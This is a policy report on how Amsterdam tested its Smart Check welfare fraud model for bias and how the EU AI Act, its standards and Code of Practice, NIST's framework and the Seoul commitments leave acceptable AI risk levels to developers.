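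In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and refers suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, said that more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city's model, Smart Check, was meant to take over the decision of which applications to investigate. The city wanted fewer investigations, with more of them finding real errors. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and hoped to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection, because anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the aim was to prevent such debts rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible.

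The city kept gender, nationality and age out of the model. It also tried to exclude data that could stand in for them, such as postcodes, which may reveal someone's ethnic background. That left 15 factors, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers chose a type of model that shows how much each factor adds to a score. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

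Leaving out nationality doesn't guarantee equal treatment, because other data may be correlated with it. Migrants may, for example, have moved house more often. The model also learned from 3,400 past investigations, so if officials had judged one group more harshly, it could learn to do the same. The city therefore decided to test the model's results as well as restrict its data. The project would continue only if Smart Check treated groups without bias and picked out applications with errors better than caseworkers did. The team knew the city would cancel the project if they found bias they couldn't correct.

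### Whom the errors fall on

To test for bias, the city had to define it. One option was to require flags to be equally reliable for every group, so that the same percentage of each group's flags turned out to be wrong. Another was to require the model to wrongly flag the same percentage of each group's applicants. Both sound fair, but they can conflict when one group's applications contain more errors.

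Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants. Serious errors appear in 100 of A's applications and 200 of B's. Two models each find 80% of the errors in each group and wrongly flag 120 people across both groups.

| Model | Group | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of group wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal burden | A | 80 | 60 | 6% | 43% |
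| Equal burden | B | 160 | 60 | 6% | 27% |
| Equal reliability | A | 80 | 40 | 4% | 33% |
| Equal reliability | B | 160 | 80 | 8% | 33% |

The models are equally accurate. Switching from equal burden to equal reliability moves 20 needless investigations from group A to group B. A city could satisfy both definitions by correctly flagging 80 people and wrongly flagging 40 in each group, but it would find 80% of the errors in group A and only 40% of those in group B.

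Amsterdam chose equal burden. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, officials had considered how needless investigations affect people, and thought equal reliability focused too narrowly on the model's efficiency. The choice is reasonable, but someone in group A could object that a flag against them is more likely to be wrong.

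The figures for the first version of Smart Check show how much depended on the definition.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

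By the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were 29% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged for investigation. Among people whose applications did not need investigating, they were 70% more likely to be flagged, and an honest applicant would probably care most about this figure. The city's measure gives a smaller gap because it divides the wrong flags by everyone in the group, including people whose applications did contain errors, and a larger share of non-Dutch applications did. But flags against Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong, so the model was biased against the Dutch if fairness means that flags should be equally reliable for both groups.

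Even the underlying error rates are uncertain, because they depend on officials' judgements, which the city admitted were partly subjective. The figures imply that officials judged about 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the non-Dutch ones to deserve investigation. If they were quicker to see problems in non-Dutch applicants' paperwork, some of that difference reflects bias.

When error rates differ, an imperfect model can't be equal on every measure, but a more accurate one can narrow some gaps without widening others. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the conflict when it says that reducing bias by one definition is mathematically guaranteed to increase it by another. In the example, halving the wrong flags in the "equal reliability" model would halve the gap in burden and keep its flags equally reliable.

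### Correcting the first model

In May 2022 the city ran the first model on about a year of past applications. Experts reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Besides the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

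The city also tested its own caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do before they automate a decision. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction from the model and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Overall, the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers.

To correct the bias, the developers changed how much each past application counted in training. Among applications that had deserved investigation, they gave less weight to those from people with a non-Western nationality and more to those from people with a Western one. They did the reverse for applications that had not deserved investigation. The new model therefore learned a weaker link between errors and the characteristics that distinguished non-Western applicants in the data.

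After this reweighting, the model wrongly flagged nearly equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants, and of Dutch and non-Dutch ones. In internal tests, it was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in reliability grew, as expected from the invented example. The first model had already wrongly flagged parents more often than other people, and the reweighted model widened that difference. The city had not checked for this, and it did not try to correct biases unrelated to nationality.

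Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned in a letter that an equal result for migrants as a whole could hide unfair treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in particular postcodes. Bias is harder to detect in these smaller groups because there are fewer people to test.

### The live pilot

The city was confident enough in Smart Check to describe it publicly before using it on real cases. In the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, the city said that Smart Check treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics and judged applications better than staff did. The entry, last changed in September 2025, still contains both claims, although it lists the algorithm as out of use.

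The pilot ran from April to August 2023, according to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, though Lighthouse Reports says it began in June. The model screened nearly 1,600 applications, this time with real consequences. When it flagged an application, one employee checked whether an investigation was needed, another investigated, and a third made the final decision.

The bias returned, but against different groups. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Caseworkers had also wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often. Nobody has established why the pattern reversed. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old process during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare it with caseworkers handling the same applications.

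Accounts of the model's accuracy conflict. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations mostly increased, while the chance that one would find a real problem barely changed. According to the city's platform, the model appeared to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. Lighthouse Reports' account is more convincing because it rests on published counts, whereas the platform gives no figures.

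A plausible reason for the extra investigations is that more than half of the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. For example, if half of the training cases were problematic and a score of 0.56 meant a 56% chance of a problem, the same score would mean a chance of about 9% if only 7% of real applications were problematic. A higher cut-off would have reduced the number of flags, as Lighthouse Reports points out, but it would not necessarily have removed the bias.

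### An objection to the purpose

The city had consulted its data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte, and all three approved the project. The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 people that included welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups, opposed it. City staff first presented Smart Check to the Council in late 2021 and held two more meetings with it. In March 2022 the Council wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued".

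The Council objected to the design of an early version of the model, which used year of birth. The developers removed age and cut the number of variables. The Council's other complaints were about whether the city should use such a model at all. It thought processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. For every 1,000 applications, the model would score about 970 people who had committed no fraud to find about 30 who had. Greater accuracy would not answer that objection, because even a perfect model would have to score all 1,000. The Council also objected that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

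The city's treatment of its elected council supported the complaint about democratic control. The council learned of the project only in March 2023, the month officials planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green Party councillor, said officials were informing the council rather than asking it to vote.

The officials' best reply was that applicants already faced scrutiny. Caseworkers read every application, their referrals were biased, and most investigations found nothing, which Bodaar said could mean the city had "wrongly harassed people". If a model could choose better, fewer innocent people would be investigated. The Council's 3% figure counted only fraud, whereas Smart Check also looked for honest mistakes, which can leave people in debt. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the Council would ever have agreed, because there was "too much emotion" in the group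 about the benefits system.

De Koning's remark doesn't answer the objection. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime Council member, agreed that the existing process discriminated and said the Council had always held that view. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with benefits that lagged behind the cost of living, constant demands for paperwork and officials' distrust of claimants. Henk Kroon of the Amsterdam Welfare Association feared that an algorithm would let officials "hide themselves behind digital walls", making mistakes harder to correct. De Zwart suggested using an algorithm to find people entitled to welfare who had not applied. If the aim was to protect vulnerable people, his suggestion deserved at least as much attention as a fraud model.

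The city used the Participation Council's advice to improve the model and went ahead. In *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* (openresearch.amsterdam), the city credits the Council with "valuable input" but does not mention that the Council wanted the project stopped. In January 2024 the elected council abolished the Participation Council because an evaluation had found that the participation system was not working properly, according to *intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (Gemeente Amsterdam [Municipality of Amsterdam], 2024). The decision does not mention Smart Check. Former members of the Participation Council cannot join a successor body, under rules published by Gemeente Amsterdam (2025). The wider dispute over who should decide includes whether public participation would work better if it could block a project.

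### How much certainty to require

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs (a member of the city's executive), announced that he was stopping the pilot. According to openresearch.amsterdam, he did so because the city could not be certain of meeting its condition of preventing unintended discrimination. The elected council agreed on 17 April 2024. The city put the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, but said this was only an estimate because existing staff had done much of the work.

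Officials on the project had wanted about another 12 months to test and refine the model. The pilot was too small to support many firm conclusions. Suppose it covered 800 men and 800 women, and wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women, about 22% more. Even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. This may be why the city called its bias analysis inconclusive while Lighthouse Reports described the same pilot as biased.

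At those rates, the city would need at least 14,000 applications, more than two years' worth at the pilot's pace, to show that the true gap was below 10%. No number of applications could prove that the gap was zero, so a condition that requires certainty will rule out every model, including one fairer than the caseworkers. The alternative is to decide how large a gap is tolerable and how strong the evidence must be.

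Amsterdam had not settled this. The city's audit office had recommended that the executive decide for itself whether algorithms were fair, and discuss with the elected council how certain the city should be that they were free of bias. The executive accepted both recommendations in Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), a letter about algorithms in general, and promised proposals for the first half of 2024. The letter is dated 10 October 2023, after the pilot had ended.

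Making fairness a condition was still useful, because critics could hold Groot Wassink to it. He later told councillors that he would have found it very difficult to justify continuing with a model that the pilot had shown to be heavily biased. The pilot also limited the harm to a few months of applications. Some exposure to such harm may be unavoidable, because the researcher Hilde Weerts says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that discrimination can really be established only after it has happened.

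The city applied no such condition to its caseworkers. When Smart Check ended, the caseworkers went back to choosing whom to investigate, although the city's analysis had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, said stopping the project was itself a decision to return to a biased process. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare system but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

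## The EU AI Act and the NIST framework: rules that leave the number to others

No law set a limit on how much bias Amsterdam's fraud model could have, so the city had to set its own. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers many systems of this kind. It bans some uses of AI. For "high-risk" systems, it requires the provider (the company or public body that develops a system and puts it on the market or into service) to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, but it doesn't define "acceptable". In the United States, the voluntary framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) doesn't define an acceptable level of risk either.

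### Bans with conditions

Article 5 of the Act lists the practices that the EU prohibits. How much each prohibition covers depends on its wording.

One of the Act's bans covers manipulation. Suppose a gambling app uses AI to work out when each user is least able to resist, then sends a misleading offer. The app breaks this ban only if it uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair the user's ability to make an informed decision, leading to a choice that the user would not otherwise have made and that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A user who loses €20 has probably not suffered significant harm, while one who loses their savings probably has. Even this ban therefore depends on a threshold that the Act doesn't quantify, and somebody has to decide where it lies. *EU AI Act prohibited practices*, an unofficial guide,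 notes that the ban doesn't automatically cover a social media feed designed to maximise engagement.

The Act bans police from using live face recognition in public places except where strictly necessary to find missing people or victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to find suspects in certain serious crimes. The country must first have passed a law allowing such use, and a court or independent authority must normally approve each use beforehand. In an emergency, police can start without approval and apply for it within 24 hours. A British force that scanned a crime hotspot for everyone on a broad watchlist would probably break these rules if it worked in the EU. The ban doesn't cover retrospective searches, such as those of Britain's mugshot database. The Act generally treats such searches as high-risk instead.

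| Prohibited practice | Must significant harm be likely? | What narrows the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Yes | Technique, distorted behaviour and harm must all be present |
| Live face recognition by police in public | No | Exceptions for listed purposes, usually with prior approval |
| Building face databases by indiscriminate scraping | No | Targeted collection falls outside it |
| Sexual images of identifiable people | No | The image must be realistic and the person must not have consented |

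The ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent is new. The European Commission's proposal to amend the Act left the list of bans unchanged, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, but several governments and political groups in the European Parliament wanted to add to it. Parliament approved the amendments in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (2026) explains that supplying or using such a system has been illegal since 2 December. A second new ban covers child sexual abuse material.

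The Commission's annual review had found that Article 5 covered neither kind of system, according to *Comissão Europeia publica relatório anual sobre a revisão das proibições*, a Portuguese government summary. By then, "nudifier" apps were already on the market. A list of prohibited outcomes protects people only from the harms its drafters thought of, so someone has to keep reviewing it.

### An acceptable risk, undefined

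Most systems that worry regulators are legal but high-risk. These include AI used in recruitment, education, public benefits and policing, as well as AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 9 sets out how their providers must manage risk.

The steps are similar to those in ISO's general standard. The provider identifies the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and then reduces them. Under the current text, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the provider must ensure that the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable". Before selling the system, the provider must also test it against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to the system's purpose, so it can't choose a pass mark to fit the results.

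Article 9 doesn't specify what rate of wrongful rejection is acceptable. Suppose two companies sell software that screens job applications, and each product assesses 20,000 qualified applicants a year. If one company decides in advance to allow its software to wrongly reject at most 5% of them and the other allows 15%, the first product could reject 1,000 qualified people a year and the second 3,000, and both would still meet their thresholds.

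The choice of metric matters as much as the figure. If 15,000 of the qualified applicants are men and 5,000 are women, and the stricter company's software wrongly rejects 4% of the men and 8% of the women, the total is

15,000 × 4% + 5,000 × 8% = 600 + 400 = 1,000.

The software meets the 5% limit while rejecting qualified women at twice the rate of qualified men. Other parts of the Act deal with bias in data, and discrimination law would still apply, but the software would pass the provider's own test if the provider had set only an overall limit.

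Article 9 is stricter about reducing risk than about how much risk may remain. Providers must eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible" through design. Unlike Britain's ALARP duty, this clause has no exception for grossly disproportionate costs. Read literally, it could require a company to spend millions on a tiny improvement. Another paragraph calls for an "appropriate balance" between measures, which gives lawyers some room to argue for proportionality. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes using established principles such as ALARP to interpret acceptable residual risk.

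A further clause limits Article 9 to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. This spares companies from answering for risks they can't control. But it may also exclude a serious risk because nobody knows how to reduce it, which would be strange for a rule about whether a system is safe enough to sell.

### The question reaches the standards bodies

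Since 1985, EU product laws have usually set "essential requirements" and left the technical details to private standards bodies. Companies don't have to follow the resulting *harmonised standards*. But once the Commission has approved a standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that products that follow it meet the legal requirements it covers.

In 2023 the Commission asked two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for high-risk AI. Their joint committee decided not to develop the risk-management standard with ISO and IEC, because of the "specificities of the European context", according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). One important difference is that ISO's general standard helps an organisation manage risks to its own objectives, whereas the AI Act protects other people.

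The committee's draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), nevertheless "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Like the medical device standard ISO 14971, it requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk. Companies would therefore decide the levels that EU lawmakers had left to the standards.

The draft still affects how a company chooses. It requires management to have a policy for setting the criteria, and it has separate procedures for individual risks and for the overall risk. Providers must also consider the "state of the art", which the draft defines partly as what people generally accept as good practice in technology. This could favour the status quo. If most recruitment software wrongly rejected 15% of qualified applicants, a company could argue that 15% was the state of the art.

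Fundamental rights are harder to fit into this approach. The draft judges violations of rights partly by their severity, as it does injuries. Engineers have long ranked injuries from a bruise to a death, but they have much less experience ranking an unfair refusal of a job against an unfair refusal of welfare. An annex to the draft discusses acceptability criteria for rights, but it is informative, so companies don't have to follow it.

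### Late standards and postponed duties

CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). In October 2025 they adopted emergency measures. If national members support a draft during the consultation known as the enquiry, CEN and CENELEC can publish it without a formal vote and will address any comments in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They also asked for small groups of experts already active on the committee to finish some of the drafts, ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported.

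These measures save time but disadvantage outsiders. If CEN and CENELEC use the shortcut for the risk-management standard, someone who objects to how it treats acceptable risk may have to wait for the second edition. By then, companies will have built their procedures around the first.

The enquiry on that standard opened on 7 May 2026, with publication planned for 30 March 2027, according to the catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management*. The German public could comment until 11 November, according to *AI Risk Management* (2026) from DIN, Germany's standards body. By late October, CEN and CENELEC had published only one of the harmonised standards, on quality management.

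The delay was one reason the EU postponed the high-risk duties. Providers of systems for uses such as recruitment and public benefits now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, instead of August 2026, and providers of AI in regulated products have until 2 August 2028. If the risk standard appears on time, the first group will have about eight months to apply it. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks the EU has only gained time. She objects that the Act requires too much of high-risk systems, and a later deadline doesn't change those requirements.

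### Value judgements in a technical committee

Before the Act was final, the legal scholars Henry Fraser and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino argued that the Commission's original approach to acceptable risk was unworkable. They supported amendments that would have let providers consider what was reasonable and weigh costs against benefits, with more stakeholder involvement and regulatory guidance. The final text moved only partly in that direction. It uses "reasonably" to limit which risks a provider must consider, but not to explain when a risk is acceptable.

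Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford argued that questions such as how much bias to tolerate are ethical and political, and that the technical committees of standards bodies lack the legitimacy to settle them for everyone. They proposed that standards instead specify tests, documentation and public reporting, to give people with a better claim to decide the information they need. In Amsterdam, that could have meant giving the elected council the rate of wrongful flags for each group and letting it choose what rates to accept.

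Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, made a related complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. It said that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting, and asked the Commission to publish the affiliations of the experts involved. The Commission's digital department had already replied that it held no documents listing these affiliations. Without them, outsiders can hardly check the claim that large companies dominate.

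The European Commission defended the division of labour in its reply to the Ombudsman. It argued that standardisation is private and based on consensus, and that the law gives the Commission no power to interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the procedure is lawful and the standard meets the Act's requirements. Seven officials observe the committee's work, and the Commission reviews each finished standard before listing it. Parliament or a member state can object afterwards.

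Leaving the details to specialists also has practical advantages. No single error rate could suit both an exam grader and a cancer detector, and legislators are not well qualified to judge which tests are reliable. But the specialists' expertise is mostly in measuring risk, and a committee can't work out from it how many qualified applicants a company may wrongly reject. The Commission's review can't settle that question either, because it compares the standard with the Act, which sets no acceptable level.

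The draft standard changes the criticism somewhat, because the committee has avoided choosing a level and left the value judgement mainly to the provider. The provider has a stronger commercial interest in a loose limit than a mixed committee would. Market regulators will be able to challenge that judgement once the duties apply, but they may have to decide case by case what "acceptable" means, after the products are in use.

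On 27 November 2026, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to be more transparent about how EU standards for AI are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Publishing the experts' affiliations would help people judge the committee's work, but it would not show what limits each company then chooses.

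### The Code of Practice: tiers that developers define

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Providers of the most capable ones must assess and mitigate *systemic risks*, meaning large-scale harms, for example to public health or safety. The Commission has not requested standards for these models and instead points developers to a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Most leading Western developers signed the Code's safety chapter, but Meta refused.

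The safety chapter covers at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, a developer normally defines **risk tiers**. These must be measurable and based on what the model can do, although developers can add other measures such as risk estimates. At least one tier must be one the model has not reached. The developer then explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and why that approach is sound. Several companies had similar tiers in their own policies before the Code existed.

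Suppose a developer sets a tier for biological weapons at the point where novices with the model's help can complete half the steps of a dangerous laboratory procedure. In tests they complete 42%. The Code also requires a safety margin, because tests can underestimate a model and safeguards can fail. If the developer thinks that better tools could add ten percentage points, it should plan for

42% + 10% = 52%,

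and treat the model as having reached the tier. It can then add safeguards and reassess the risk.

Signatories agree to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise, they must take appropriate measures, such as restricting the model, withdrawing it or adding safeguards. This is a more definite commitment than Article 9 contains, but the developer still chose to set the tier at 50%. The same model would have been well below a tier set at 70%.

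Developers must also decide who inside the company is responsible for risk. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis by DG CNECT, the Commission's digital department, describes four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that this management works. The people responsible need enough money, staff, information and computing power to do the job. These requirements should make it harder for a company to release a dangerous model without anyone clearly accepting the risk.

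### What the Commission can enforce

The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself, require a company to reduce risks, and restrict or withdraw the model from the EU market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

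The Commission enforces the Act rather than the Code. A company that ignores its own risk tiers would give the Commission good evidence that it isn't managing systemic risk properly. A company that follows very loose tiers is a harder case, because officials would have to show that the tiers were inadequate when the law sets no numerical threshold to compare them with. Signing the Code doesn't settle the matter in the company's favour, since only meeting harmonised standards creates a presumption of compliance with the Act.

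By November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, including how many there were and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter from civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament, which urges the EU to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. The signatories warn that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify those claims. Verification would help to show whether a model had reached a risk tier, but it would not show whether that tier had been set at the right level.

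### NIST: no tolerance, but a point at which to stop

NIST, an American government agency that develops measurements and standards, published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. NIST explains in the chapter *Framing Risk* (2023) that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". It says organisations should follow existing rules for their sector and, where there are none, "define reasonable risk tolerance" themselves.

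NIST's main reason for not setting risk tolerance itself is that acceptable risk depends heavily on context and use, and changes as technology and social norms do. It also wanted a flexible framework that would add to existing practice. AI risk was hard to measure too, because researchers had not agreed on reliable methods and laboratory results may not match what happens in real use. NIST concedes that a risk management framework may not yet be ready to use in some contexts, because problems with specifying risk tolerance are unresolved.

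Yet NIST says in the same chapter that if a system presents "unacceptable negative risk levels", development and deployment should cease safely until the organisation can manage the risks sufficiently. It gives three examples: significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already happening, or catastrophic risks are present. These examples help in extreme cases, but waiting until harm is imminent is late for a method that is supposed to set limits in advance. In less extreme cases, the organisation has to decide what it finds unacceptable.

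The ACLU (2022), an American civil liberties organisation, raised this problem when it commented on a NIST draft that advised stopping where a system presented the "highest risk". It objected that it was unclear who would decide what counted as highest, or how. NIST changed the wording to "unacceptable" in the final version, but still didn't specify who decides or how.

More broadly, the ACLU thought it unrealistic to expect companies to use a voluntary framework to decide whether to give up profit from a product they had already invested in. It also objected to treating "society" as having a single risk tolerance, because the people who build a system are often not the people it harms. The draft gave affected communities a "consultative" role, but the ACLU wanted them to be key decision-makers. Amsterdam's experience with its Participation Council shows that a consultative role can guarantee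 little.

Some of the ACLU's proposals did not require a number from NIST. It suggested that organisations publish the bright lines they refuse to cross and the conditions under which they would abandon a project. It also wanted NIST to present shutting down a system as a normal outcome and to include case studies of shutdowns. Amsterdam later came close to this approach with Smart Check.

The committee that advises the US government on AI had recommended that federal agencies adopt the framework. Four of its members, writing for themselves, pointed out that the government would then have to define its own risk tolerance, just as a company would, and protect civil rights as it did so (Haven, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2023, *Implementing the NIST AI RMF With a Rights-Respecting Approach*). This matters because a person can often avoid a company's product, but can't take a benefits claim to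 a different government. An agency also can't treat unlawful discrimination as a tolerable risk.

NIST's argument about context is a good reason not to set one number for every use of AI, but a weaker reason to let each organisation keep its own number private. A hospital and a bank may need different limits, but patients and borrowers could judge those limits if they could see them. NIST is now revising the framework and could ask organisations to publish their risk tolerance without setting it for them.

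## The Seoul commitments: turning intolerable risk into capability thresholds

NIST let each organisation keep its risk tolerance private. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish the thresholds at which they would consider a risk intolerable. Most of those that did defined their thresholds by what a model can do rather than how much harm it is likely to cause.

### What the companies promised

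Britain and South Korea, the summit's hosts, announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Zhipu from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024).

In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agreed to publish a safety policy before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The policy would set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" without adequate safeguards, explain how the company had chosen those thresholds, and give examples of intolerable situations. The company would continue developing or deploying a model only if it judged that the risk remaining after safeguards would stay below the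 threshold. If no safeguards could achieve that, it would not develop or deploy the model at all. The full text is in AGORA's online archive of AI policy documents.

Beth Barnes, who heads the AI evaluation organisation METR, called the thresholds "red lines". But a company may cross one if its safeguards are good enough, so only the final promise prohibits anything.

The companies also agreed to take "input from trusted actors" when they set thresholds, including their home governments (those of the countries where they have their headquarters) "as appropriate". If criminals used an American model to attack a French hospital, the commitments would not have specifically required the company to consult the French government about its thresholds. The public has an even weaker role, because companies must explain only "how, if at all" academics, civil society and the public help to assess the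 risks and the policy. A company could comply by saying that these groups are not involved.

The commitments are voluntary. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed them but said regulation would have to accompany them. According to the survey in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), ten of the 16 companies had published a policy of this kind by January 2026. IBM and Samsung had made limited disclosures that did not cover frontier risks, and Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had published nothing.

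### Why they chose capabilities

The commitments let companies define thresholds by capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or the way people will use a model. It should also be possible to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, which favours thresholds based on capabilities because testers can already measure them. To estimate the risk of cyberattacks, a developer would also need to know how many criminals will use the model, how often they will succeed and how well their victims will recover.

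The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* points out another difficulty. Risk thresholds require trade-offs between values, which people beyond the developers should discuss.

A capability threshold only postpones that discussion. In a later report, the Frontier Model Forum explains that most policies work in two steps. A capability threshold first identifies models that need closer attention, and the company then decides whether its safeguards make them safe enough to release. At this second step, Amazon asks whether safeguards "appropriately mitigate the risks", without specifying how much risk is tolerable.

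Many of the capability thresholds are vague too. Jackson and colleagues found that seven companies had set them for cyberattacks. Google's refers to "sufficient uplift" (extra help to an attacker) and Microsoft's to "meaningful uplift", but testers can't determine from either phrase when a model has crossed the threshold. Magic, a smaller developer, has a more precise criterion, which is met if the model makes it at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker to find unknown software flaws or break critical infrastructure. But whether a tenfold reduction is tolerable depends on how many more attacks would follow.

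### Working back from a tolerable harm

Koessler and colleagues propose deriving capability thresholds from a limit on harm. The developer first decides how much risk is tolerable, then models how capabilities could lead to harm, and finally looks for the capability level at which the risk would exceed the limit.

Suppose a developer will tolerate $500 million a year in added damage from ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay. Criminals attempt 2,000 attacks a year, and each costs the victim $5 million if it succeeds. The model may therefore raise the success rate by

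$500 million ÷ (2,000 × $5 million) = 5 percentage points.

Next, the developer breaks an attack into steps. Suppose criminals get into 40% of the networks they target, spread through half of those, and lock the files in half of the networks they have spread through. Their success rate is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 10%, so the model may raise it to 15%. If the model helps only with spreading, it reaches the limit when criminals can spread through 75% of the networks they enter:

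0.4 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 15%.

The developer can now write a capability threshold that requires extra safeguards once testers with the model's help can take over 75% of realistic practice networks. A careful developer would choose a lower figure, because practice networks may be harder than real ones in ways nobody has noticed.

This method requires the developer to consider how likely harm is. Koessler and colleagues think companies have mostly asked whether a capability *could* lead to large-scale harm, which can make a threshold needlessly strict if few criminals have access to the model or defences are improving. The method also lets a developer compare risks. If it uses the same unit of harm for cyberattacks and biological weapons, it can check that it isn't far stricter about one than the other.

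The answer is fragile, however. The calculation assumes that the model doesn't change the number of attacks. If it makes them so cheap that criminals attempt 4,000 a year, the damage with an unchanged success rate of 10% is

4,000 × 10% × $5 million = $2 billion,

compared with $1 billion before. The added damage is twice the limit, although the model hasn't made any single attack more likely to succeed and could be well below the capability threshold. To stay within the limit, the success rate would have to *fall* to 7.5%.

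An AI system could quite plausibly change the number of attacks. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in about a month in early 2025. A better model of the path to harm would include such effects, but somebody would have to estimate them before the product was on the market.

The limit of $500 million also needs a justification. Koessler and colleagues describe how maritime regulators borrowed a ratio of risk to benefit from aviation, using company revenue to measure the benefit. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI, since a company may earn little from a scientific advance that helps millions of people. The period also matters, because a limit on harm within 12 months would fit the business year but could miss harm from a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

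Adding up damage also treats 100 attacks costing $5 million each the same as one costing $500 million. Some regulators are stricter about large disasters. In the Dutch nuclear industry, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be 100 times less likely.

Given these uncertainties, Koessler and colleagues would let a company keep a capability threshold that its risk estimates suggest is too loose, if the capability is very beneficial or the company has good reason to distrust the estimates. That is sensible while the estimates are poor. But a company has an incentive to distrust estimates it doesn't like, so it should at least have to publish its reasons.

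### Adding safeguards and uncertainty

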